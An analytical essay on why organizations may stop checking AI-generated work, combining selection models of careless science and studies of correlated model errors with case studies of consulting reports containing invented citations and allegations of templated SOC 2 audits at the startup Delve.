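Suppose 10% of suppliers leave AI output unchecked. Because they are cheaper and faster, clients are 10% more likely to keep them each round, and new firms are 10% more likely to copy them. The ratio of unchecked to checked suppliers starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round, so half of suppliers are unchecked after about 23 rounds (1.1ⁿ = 9). That is 23 years if clients choose suppliers annually, but less than two years if they choose monthly. The share rises only from 10% to 10.9% in the first round, so the change is hard to see at first. With a 1% advantage, reaching half would take about 220 rounds.

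Unchecked suppliers can lose market share if outsiders expose enough of their errors. Suppose each supplier delivers one report per round, and clients drop any supplier whose error an outsider exposes. In the first case above, a fifth of unchecked reports have errors and outsiders expose 5% of those, so 1% of the unchecked suppliers disappear each round. The rest still reach half of the market in about 26 rounds. If outsiders expose 50% of the errors, 10% of the unchecked suppliers disappear each round, which slightly outweighs their advantage (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), so their share shrinks.

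Careful suppliers may also leave the market because nobody will pay for their care. Cao describes this for work that draws on years of human learning, and the same reasoning applies to checking. Suppose a careful report is worth $100,000 to a client and a careless one $60,000. If half of all reports are careful and clients can't tell which, they will pay up to $80,000 for any report. A firm that spends $85,000 on each careful report has to close or stop being careful. As firms do either, the average report gets worse and clients offer less, which drives out more careful firms. Economists call this adverse selection. Clients could avoid it by inspecting reports, but in Cao's model they inspect only if the difference in value, multiplied by how reliably inspection detects it, exceeds the cost of inspecting.

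### A precedent in science

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a community of 100 laboratories in which selection of this kind ruins the research even though no lab cheats. One in ten of the hypotheses the labs test is true. Journals publish new results only if they are positive. Each lab puts an effort of 1 to 100 into avoiding false positives, which are results that support a false hypothesis. Labs that put in more effort run fewer studies. In each round an old lab closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small changes.

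The labs start with an effort of 75, at which they correctly identify 80% of true hypotheses and mistake 5% of false ones for true. When Smaldino and McElreath held the 80% rate fixed and let effort evolve, effort collapsed. Their formulas give a lab at the starting effort about an 8% chance of producing a publishable new result in each round, and about 36% of those results are false. At the minimum effort, that chance rises to 68%, and 88% of the results are false.

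In the simulation, labs that happen to be less careful publish more, so more new labs inherit their methods, even though no researcher responds to incentives. Similarly, if a consulting firm keeps promoting the people who deliver the most reports, and they train the next recruits, the firm could come to check very little without anyone deciding that accuracy doesn't matter.

Smaldino and McElreath also let labs repeat each other's studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. A simpler version of the simulation shows why. With enough replication, careful labs could do better on average, but the most successful labs of all were a few careless ones that avoided failed replications by luck. The checking inequality compares averages, so it can miss this effect.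 Checking may benefit firms on average and still die out if everyone copies the few most successful firms.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) independently rebuilt the simulation and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, replications were so easy to publish that labs did almost nothing else for a while, but they did them carelessly, and effort still collapsed. When checks count as output, they can apparently become as careless as the work they are supposed to check.

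Random audits can prevent the decline in the simulation, as Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) showed in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*. Only 0.2% of runs avoided the collapse without audits, compared with 71% when 1.35% of papers were audited and 95% when 1.94% were. This result depended on the assumption that an audit makes the audited lab more careful, along with the labs it founded or came from. Without that assumption the audits achieved almost nothing, and they also failed when quality was already low at the start.

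*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) uses a version of the model in which a lab that works harder also picks better hypotheses to test, which helps it publish. The bad outcome remains possible, but there is now a stable good outcome too, and the starting point determines which one the labs reach. The equivalent for a consulting firm would be if careful researchers also had better ideas that clients could recognize. Doing the research properly might lead to such ideas, but checking a finished report for invented references seems unlikely to.

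There is less evidence that real science has followed the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Average power for small effects was only 0.24 and had not risen in about five decades, despite repeated calls for larger studies. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and note that scientists' careers rarely depend on publication counts alone. A consulting firm's success depends on even more factors, including price, personal relationships and industry knowledge, so any selection for unchecked work could be much weaker.

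### Imperfect checks and shared errors

The inequality applies to a check that catches every error. If a check catches only some, its benefit shrinks in proportion. In the case with a 50% chance of exposure, a check that catches 60% of errors saves $19,200, slightly less than its $20,000 cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. Under that rule, switching to a more thorough check is worthwhile only if the added cost is no more than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance that the check can prevent one and by the increase in the catch rate.

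Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything, but passing such a check may be weak evidence that the whole document is accurate. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) show in *More Claims, Less Evidence* that this evidence is weaker for longer documents, and especially weak when errors are few. Suppose a report has 100 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer looks up ten at random. The reviewer has an 81% chance of missing both invented references. If 20 were invented, the chance of missing them all would be only about 10%.

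Checking AI output with a second model helps less if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

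Taking a vote among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to pick it. Shared errors are less of a problem for checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as looking up a reference in a library catalog.

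Shared errors can also make losses arrive together. If a firm writes 200 reports with the same model, many of them may contain the same mistake. This doesn't change the average loss if the losses add up. But an outsider who finds the mistake in one report will probably look for it in the others, so the chance of exposure rises for all of them. The firm could then face 40 embarrassments in a month, which might ruin it even if it could survive one a year.

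### Rare, very large losses

Suppose that, besides the $5,000 expected loss in the first case, each unchecked report has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $100 million disaster. That adds $20,000 to the expected loss, so the $20,000 check now pays. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds only $10,000, and the check doesn't pay. A firm that writes 100 reports a year would expect one disaster in 50 years at the higher risk and one in 100 years at the lower, so neither the firm nor its clients can learn from experience which risk it faces. Even at the higher risk, more than four in five such firms would get through their first ten years without a disaster, during which they would be cheaper than competitors who check.

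The firm may also be unable to pay for the damage. Bauer (2026), the founder of a compliance advisory firm, points out in the working paper *Three Ceilings* that an expert firm's promise to compensate its clients is limited by the money it has. If the firm in this example has assets of $10 million, it can lose at most $10 million in a disaster, so a 1 in 5,000 chance adds only $2,000 to its expected loss. The firm then skips the $20,000 check because it costs more than the firm's total expected loss of $7,000. If the disaster happens, its clients or the public bear the other $90 million.

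## What happened when consulting firms published reports with invented sources?

In 2025 and 2026, outsiders exposed invented or garbled sources in publications by Deloitte, KPMG, EY, PwC and Accenture. Clients had paid for only two of these publications, both by Deloitte. The Australian case is the best documented, because two government departments released their correspondence with the firm.

### The Australian welfare report

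Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on income support who miss their obligations face penalties such as suspended payments. An IT system applies many of these penalties automatically. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for an assurance review of whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy, and suggest improvements. It delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July, for about A$440,000.

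Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university, with a book that was outside her field and that he had never heard of. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) says Rudge knew at once that either an AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret". He alerted the press, and on 22 August a journalist wrote to the department.

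The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released the journalist's questions, along with other letters, under freedom-of-information law. Crawford had confirmed that two works Deloitte attributed to her did not exist, though she had published blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. An article by Terry Carney existed under another title, but Deloitte had cited it in support of a principle of software design. The journalist pointed out that it was an argument about the conditions attached to welfare.

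*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported more errors. Deloitte cited a nonexistent report that it attributed to Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor. It also invented a quotation from a Federal Court judgment in a leading case about robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for claiming debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26, which the judgment does not have, and misspelled the judge's name.

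Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code. But shortly before issuing the reports, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to shorten a summary of the robodebt case and to "complete and format" the citations. They gave the AI their source list and draft citations, and asked it to follow a style guide. Deloitte confirmed that AI had introduced errors into the citations, and that staff who reviewed the output had caught only some of them.

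Deloitte apologized to the employment department only for poorly transcribed references, and the department objected that nobody had told it AI was the cause. In a letter of 8 September, a deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte to correct what it had told the Department of Finance, and noted that the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She also asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 (about 22% of the total), because the contract had made it depend on a final report of professional quality. Finance officials told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had repaid this sum, according to The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

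The department published a corrected version on 3 October, just before a long weekend. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list. It had also disclosed in the methodology section that it used a tool built on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Rudge called this a confession and said that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis.

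The letters, however, suggest that the tool Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report was the one the department had approved for analyzing code. When Deloitte listed its changes for the department, it did not mention disclosing the AI that had completed the citations. A reader of the corrected report could therefore easily blame the code analysis for the invented books. The department had to publish further corrections on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

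Deloitte has also given two accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with the firm's policies but had missed some errors. In a letter of apology on 14 October, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). If staff did review the citations, the firm carried out a check that didn't work, which is what Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling. If they skipped the review, they ignored the firm's rule, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Enforcing the rule more strictly would fix the problem only if staff had skipped the review.

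### What were the citations for?

Deloitte told the department that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations, and the department kept all of them. The corrected report gives readers the same assurance in a note quoted in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025).

A book that doesn't exist can't have influenced the analysis, so deleting references to it leaves the analysis unchanged. But Deloitte had cited two nonexistent works by Crawford about a dozen times, and if they contributed nothing to the reasoning, the citations must have had another purpose. Institutional theory suggests that they were there to show that the writers had done what careful analysts do, which references can do as long as they look right.

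Rishniw's letter shows that the references mattered to the client in some way. She wrote that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis and created a reputational risk for both the department and Deloitte. The department had expected expert advice "underpinned by clear evidence", and a report with invented sources no longer looked like such advice, whether or not its findings were sound.

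The academic works Deloitte cited may have been only background, as they are in many honest reports. Its statement of assurance, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, lists six methods, only one of which is a review of academic literature. The others include evaluating the IT system, reading legislation and program documents, and interviewing staff. Deloitte found poor documentation and undetected defects in the system, and an examiner can establish both without reading law journals. Even if the academic works were meant as evidence, a conclusion with other independent support can stand without them.

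Another possible explanation is that Deloitte's staff had read real sources and the AI garbled their titles. Crawford's blog posts fit this explanation, but Carney's article fits it less well because it is about welfare conditions and, even with the right title, is not evidence about software design.

Comparing the two versions of the report would help settle the matter by showing whether each claim that cited a deleted reference now has a real source, has no source, or is gone. Many new sources would suggest that the AI had mostly garbled citations to real work. If most of the claims remain without a source, the references were probably there for appearance. Deloitte sent the department a version with the changes marked, but labeled it as not for distribution.

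Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that the findings are sound rests mainly on the word of Deloitte and the department, neither of which had much to gain from finding that the work had to be redone. Deloitte called its re-examination of the report independent, but its own chief risk officer directed it. The department had already begun to act on the most urgent recommendations.

### A Canadian health plan

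The same defense is harder to accept in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. In May 2025 the provincial government released a 526-page Deloitte report on staffing its health service, which was short of nurses and doctors. The government had paid just under $1.6 million for it. That November, a local news outlet, the Independent, found that several of the papers cited in the report did not exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Some were attributed to real researchers who had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, had worked with only three of the six people named as her co-authors.

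The Independent found that Deloitte had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If an estimate of what a measure costs or achieves came from a paper that doesn't exist, the writer needs another source or another estimate, whereas deleting a legal reference from a report about computer code doesn't change the defects in the code. Deloitte Canada replied that it stood firmly behind its recommendations and was making "a small number of citation corrections" that did not affect the findings. It said it had used AI only to support a few of the research citations, not to write the report.

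### Papers written to win business

Most of the remaining cases involve marketing papers, which consulting firms call thought leadership and publish for free to show potential clients that they know a subject. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, investigated such papers in a series called *Chasing the Hallucinations*. The counts below come from GPTZero for every firm except Deloitte.

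| Publication | Purpose | Faulty citations | The firm's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia, welfare system review | Paid client work | More than a dozen references and footnotes deleted | Corrected it, repaid A$97,587, stood by the findings |
| Deloitte Canada, health staffing plan | Paid client work | Several nonexistent papers | Promised corrections, stood by the recommendations |
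| KPMG, paper on agentic AI | Marketing | 40 of 45 inaccurate or too vague to verify | Withdrew it and began an investigation |
| EY Canada, paper on loyalty program fraud | Marketing | 16 of 27 nonexistent, four more doubtful | Withdrew it and began a review |
| PwC Middle East, four papers | Marketing | Four fabricated, many others not supporting the claim | Said it was updating a limited number of citations |
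| Accenture and IE University, farm policy paper | Policy research | 15 of 89 flagged | Blamed human error, promised to republish |

These counts do not all measure the same thing. Most of KPMG's 40 faulty citations, the count that looks worst, point loosely to a real page but give the wrong title. GPTZero classed 16 of them as hallucinations under a strict definition. Its investigators also checked whether the sources supported KPMG's claims, which matters more to a reader than a wrong title. Of the 33 sources they could identify, 12 supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not.

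KPMG's paper was about agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It said that a Japanese railway was using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the bank UBS and three public bodies (London's transport authority, the Swiss national railway and Britain's National Health Service) told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly. These were more than citation errors, since the case studies themselves were wrong.

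EY's consultants in Canada had used their paper to promote cybersecurity services, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. The paper gives $200 billion first as the value of all loyalty points in the world and later as the value of unredeemed points alone, and it cites a different nonexistent source each time. GPTZero traced one of these sources, a supposed McKinsey report, to a blog post published six months before EY's paper. So EY, or the AI its staff used, had apparently copied a fake citation that was already online. A Canberra Times article that cited EY's paper then appeared in more than 60 Australian newspapers.

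PwC's errors were mainly claims that the cited sources didn't support. In one paper, PwC said that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse. GPTZero found no support for this in the cited sources and little sign that the framework existed anywhere else, although PwC had run surveys under that name in Australia. In another paper, PwC said that China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the figure in the cited source is 3.58 million. One footnote still had a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the errors.

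The Accenture case of November 2026 is the least clear. Despite its headline, Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) explains that GPTZero flagged 31 citations but did not prove that 31 sources were nonexistent. Only 15 were in the paper Accenture published with IE University. The other 16 were in two research papers by Accenture staff that were not official company publications. The joint paper cited a study of African cocoa for a claim about detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador. Accenture said it had found human error and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it reached that conclusion.

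Marketing papers fit institutional theory better than client reports do in some ways. Their purpose is to make a firm look knowledgeable, and few readers will act directly on a figure for loyalty points. In the checking inequality, u is therefore small, and the firm's main reason to check is the risk that someone exposes it. For the same reason, these papers are weak evidence about the quality of paid work, since a firm might let a junior employee write a brochure with a chatbot and still check the reports it sells.

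### Who found the errors?

In both paid cases, an outsider found the errors after the client had published the report. In Australia, Rudge recognized the name of a colleague, Crawford, and needed only a moment to suspect that the book attributed to her was invented. In Canada, a news outlet investigated. Even the Department of Finance learned of the Australian errors from the press. Spotting the invented book took quite specific expertise, because a civil servant could have read its title without suspecting anything.

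The public cases show that a report with invented references can get past both the firm's review and the client's, but they don't show that clients generally fail to check. When a client finds an invented source in a draft, the consultants fix it and the public never hears of it. The public would therefore hear only about the sources that clients missed, even if most clients checked carefully.

The cases also don't show how common such reports are. GPTZero searches for public reports by large consulting firms, scans them automatically and releases its findings one report at a time. Nobody can calculate a rate from these findings without knowing how many reports it scanned and found clean. It also can't scan confidential client reports, which are most of what consultants write. Researchers have been able to estimate a rate for academic papers, which are public and easy to count. Raconteur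 cites a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in about 57 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, a twelvefold increase since 2023. The rate for consulting reports, which don't go through peer review, might be higher or lower.

GPTZero also has a commercial interest. It ends its investigations by inviting readers to try its software, and it announced the EY findings through a communications firm, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. The company says its citation checker catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but admits false alarms are more common than misses because the software flags anything it can't find online.

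This interest affects different claims to different degrees. Anyone can look for a cited report and see whether it exists, and the Financial Times confirmed many of the errors. GPTZero's statements that an AI wrote a passage are harder to confirm. Fortune (2026) notes that critics have often faulted AI detectors for false positives. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) treats the extent of AI's involvement in the KPMG paper as unconfirmed. People also got references wrong before language models existed, and without a count of errors in older consulting reports, it is hard to say how much AI has added. (Governments have published invented sources in documents they wrote themselves, so the problem is not peculiar to consultants.)

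These cases firmly establish only one of the three claims about plausible errors, which is that the errors occur. The two governments paid for reports with invented sources, but they would presumably have paid the same for sound reports. The only reward for leaving the references unchecked would be the time Deloitte saved, and nobody outside the firm knows how much that was.

### What exposure cost the firms

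The A$97,587 refund alone would be a weak deterrent if invented sources are rarely exposed. Suppose that checking every reference in a report like the Australian one costs A$5,000 (a hypothetical figure). If the refund were the firm's only loss, checking would save money only if more than about 5% of unchecked reports led to such a refund. Deloitte's actual loss was certainly larger, because it also had to review the whole report again, answer to two departments and apologize, and newspapers in several countries covered the story.

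The political response was mild at first. Finance officials called Deloitte's behavior "troubling" but not unethical. On 9 October, the Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee questioned the employment department about the report and about consultants' use of AI generally, according to a summary of the committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025). The Greens called for a full refund and promoted their bill to ban unethical suppliers from federal work for up to five years. The department, which had signed contracts worth almost A$25 million with Deloitte since 2021, declined to say whether it would hire the firm again.

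None of this shows that a firm lost work. Showing that would require comparing contract records and tender results from before and after each exposure with those of firms that weren't exposed. The firms' public replies don't reveal much about their internal controls either. KPMG and EY said they were looking into what had happened, and Deloitte said that "appropriate actions" were under way, but none of them announced a specific new check. A consulting firm can take down a bad marketing paper without facing the court fines that lawyers risk when they cite invented cases.

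The dates weakly suggest that one firm's embarrassment did not quickly lead every other firm to check its references. The Australian refund became news on 5 October 2025. KPMG's paper appeared later that month and may have been finished before the news broke, but EY's appeared in late 2025 and some of PwC's and Accenture's in 2026. In September 2026, *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) still described hallucinations as uncontrolled at even the world's largest accounting firms.

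### Do clients hire consultants for legitimacy?

Critics of consulting have long argued that clients hire consultants to legitimize decisions they have already made. A chief executive who wants to close a division can point to a respected firm's report, and the firm takes some of the blame. If this is the main use of consulting, a report needs to look professional and carry a famous firm's name, and invented references won't make it less useful to the client unless someone exposes them.

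The Australian report does not fit this view very well. Deloitte criticized the department's system and, according to the Greens, could not assure the government that the system complied with the law. A client that only wanted approval would not have wanted these findings. The department might still have benefited from ordering an independent review, whatever the result.

*What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) provides much broader evidence on whether consulting changes anything. Belgian value-added tax records show sales between businesses, so the three economists could see which firms paid any of the ten largest strategy and management consultancies between 2002 and 2023. They linked these payments to the firms' accounts, then looked for firms whose consulting spending suddenly rose by at least €50,000 and to at least three times its average over the previous three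 years. These firms raised their consulting spending by about €600,000 on average, or 3% of their wage bill.

The economists compared these firms with similar ones in the same industry that had not hired consultants, weighting the comparison group to resemble the clients. Over five years, value added per worker rose by 3.6% more among the clients, and average wages rose by 2.7%. Workers' share of the firms' income did not fall, and profits dipped slightly at first, if they changed at all. These results are evidence against another common suspicion, that consultants mainly help owners and managers take money from workers. The gains were larger at firms that were initially less productive.

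The Belgian results are good evidence against the legitimation view if it claims that consulting is only for show and changes nothing in the business. They are weaker evidence against a subtler version that Bijnens and colleagues describe, in which outside approval lets managers do things they could not otherwise have done, or do them with less conflict. A manager who already wanted to cut staff, and could do so once a consultant had recommended it, would produce much the same figures. Value added per worker rose because revenue and value added were stable or slightly higher while employment fell a little, though the fall was not statistically significant. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs and not just labor, did not rise on average, although a transfer of better methods would probably have raised it.

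Bijnens and colleagues also warn that part of the effect may be selection, because consultants were not assigned to firms at random and a firm may hire them when it is about to reorganize anyway. Their method also prevented them from testing whether clients were already developing differently from other firms before the consultants arrived. They cite randomized trials in India and Mexico that found consulting improved performance, but the firms in those trials had less developed management than a typical client in a rich country.

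Some consulting projects have measurable goals, which give the client a reason to care whether the advice is right. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 37 current and former consultants, and 39% said their projects often used cost reduction as a measure of success. Smaller shares named revenue growth or profit margins, and many projects had no formal measure. Source Global Research, which studies the consulting industry, says clients judge a project's value at least as much by what they personally gained, such as recognition at work, as by what it did for their organization. A manager can get that recognition well before anyone knows whether the advice worked.

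The Belgian data end in 2023, when language models had only just come into wide use, and don't include what the consultants wrote. The accuracy of a report's footnotes is also separate from the quality of its advice, so a report with false sources can still make a company more productive. To test the legitimation view directly, researchers would need to know what managers had decided before they hired consultants. They could then see whether clients who had already decided were less likely to notice or care that the sources were false.

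## What do compliance certificates and legally required evidence show?

A company that hires consultants usually hopes to learn something, even if it also wants their approval, but a company buys a security certificate mostly because a customer has asked for one. The customer may then file it without reading it. Some laws create a similar demand by requiring a government agency to write down its reasons for a decision. Institutional theory should apply to these documents better than to almost any others, because organizations must have them even though often nobody has to use them.

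But a legal duty to give evidence also gives opponents something to attack, and a lawsuit gives them a reason to read the footnotes.

### Audits of the paperwork

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditing in Britain spread during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other organizations. Power called audits "rituals of verification", though he did not mean that auditors are idle or dishonest. Outsiders can rarely observe the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so auditors examine the organization's system for controlling quality, checking whether it has a policy, follows a procedure and keeps records. Organizations respond by building systems that produce records for auditors to check. An auditor can then do everything properly and still learn little about the teaching or the care.

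Power also observed that audit failures rarely discredit auditing. When an audited company collapses, critics blame the particular auditor and call for stricter audits.

KPMG approved the accounts of three American banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, shortly before they collapsed in 2023. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that KPMG knew of at least six factors that could threaten Silicon Valley Bank's survival when it finalized its audit, 14 days before the collapse. An audit opinion covers whether a bank's accounts are fair, not whether the bank is well run, so a collapse soon afterward does not prove that the audit was bad. Depositors may not have known that audit opinions are limited in this way.

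Auditors now use AI too. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before auditors could use it, but they did not formally measure whether the tools improved the quality of audits. They were controlling their AI much as Power says auditors control other organizations, by checking that a procedure exists. The firms may have started measuring since then. They could do so by running a tool on old accounts with known misstatements and counting how many it finds.

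### When courts accept the form

In the 1960s, American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers should comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers promoted as protection against lawsuits. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues, analyzed federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the structures worked. Judges did so more readily when the plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly.

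Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates end up shaping what counts as obeying it. This extends Meyer and Rowan's argument, because in Edelman's cases formal structures helped organizations even when someone questioned them in court, so organizations can expect less harm from exposure.

Judges may be right to give some weight to a grievance procedure, since employers that have one may discriminate less. Published opinions also leave out the cases that employers settled, and employers with poor procedures may settle more often. But a written policy, like a cover letter, is weaker evidence now that a language model can produce one in minutes.

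### How a SOC 2 report is supposed to work

An attestation is a formal statement by an outside examiner that an organization meets a standard. The attestation that technology companies in the United States most often need is a SOC 2 report, which covers how a company protects the data it holds. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and licensed, independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

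The company describes its system and the controls it claims to have, such as encrypting laptops or closing the accounts of people who leave. The accountant then designs tests, examines the evidence and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many large customers won't buy software without one. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the compliance company Scytale rented billboards and a truck with an LED screen during New York Tech Week in 2026. The ads told startups that their prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have. Scytale sells help with getting these reports, so it had reason to exaggerate the problem.

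Suppose the startup needs the report to win a $100,000 contract. A quick report costs $6,000, a thorough examination costs $30,000, and the customer will accept either. The thorough one is worth the extra $24,000 to the startup only if it reduces its own expected losses from a security failure by more than that. Losses to the customer, or to the patients whose records it holds, don't count unless somebody can make the startup pay for them.

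The examiner has to be independent because the startup wants a favorable opinion and the customer can't repeat the tests. Under the professional standards, examiners must be independent in fact and appearance, may not take on management's responsibilities, and must design their work to catch deliberate as well as accidental failures. If whoever prepares the evidence also writes the conclusions, the report is only the company's description of itself, signed by an accountant. Even in a proper examination, the company chooses and pays its examiner. Economists have run experiments to test how this arrangement affects honesty.

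### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software that it says uses AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations in days instead of months. It raised $32 million in July 2025. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of its customers published a long accusation against the company. The accusation, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), draws on the experience of several customers, a leaked spreadsheet, and leaked audit reports.

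The central allegation is that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that the audit firms then approved them without real testing. According to Development Corporate, a business blog, the accuser also says the reports were nearly identical, with the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

The accuser also says that Delve's platform came with the evidence already filled in. Customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, three simulated security incidents and a list of ten default risks. They could publish a web page describing their security measures as soon as they logged in. The accuser's own page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and data-recovery exercises that the company never carried out.

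The accuser is unusually frank about the customer's side. Delve first quoted $15,000, then dropped to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included, after the customer mentioned a competitor. The customer's staff knew that the ready-made policies were inaccurate and that sending them to clients would technically be lying, but adopted them because they had no time to rewrite them. The page of security measures helped the customer close deals. When staff doubted that an auditor would accept any of this, Delve named well-known startups that used the same process, and the staff "just took their word for it". This resembles what DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic pressure, and also Tolbert and Zucker's point about learning from earlier adopters, since each customer treated the others as evidence that somebody had checked.

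These admissions make the account somewhat more believable because they embarrass the author, but the author is anonymous and has a grievance.

### Delve's denial

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusation. It says that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that similar wording is normal because everyone works from the same standards. It also says that the minutes and policies are templates that customers must review and change, as on other compliance platforms.

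Some of this is reasonable. Every report will contain the standard wording for the auditor's opinion, and a shared grammatical error shows that the reports came from one template but doesn't show that nobody tested the controls. But Delve itself says that its platform gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit before the auditors test the controls. An early draft can be harmless if it contains only the description of the system, which the customer is supposed to supply. If it also contains the results of tests that nobody has done yet, it is what the accuser alleges. The auditors' working papers would show which it was, because they should record what each auditor examined and when.

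In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologized to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted all automation that interacts with audits. Kaushik also said that the evidence came from an attacker who bought the product under false pretenses, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots. If so, the attacker may have broken the law, but the stolen documents could still be genuine.

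The accuser named Accorp as one of two audit firms that handled nearly all of Delve's recent customers, but Accorp denied any affiliation with Delve, Development Corporate reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* says several customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, according to Hills, who describes the allegations as still contested. Infinity Compliance, relaying the Economic Times, says Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed the split. Customers and investors can make business decisions like these without deciding whether an accusation is true.

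Another customer, the software company Scape, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) on the day it learned of the accusation. The statement says that Scape's security controls exist whether or not Delve verified them properly. Deloitte similarly told its clients that its findings stood without the invented references. Scape may well be right, because a company can be secure without a valid certificate. But a certificate is meant to give customers better evidence than the company's word, and Scape was offering its word after a review that took less than a day.

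IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may bear the liability if they relied on flawed certificates. If courts and regulators agree, customers will have a reason to read the reports they collect.

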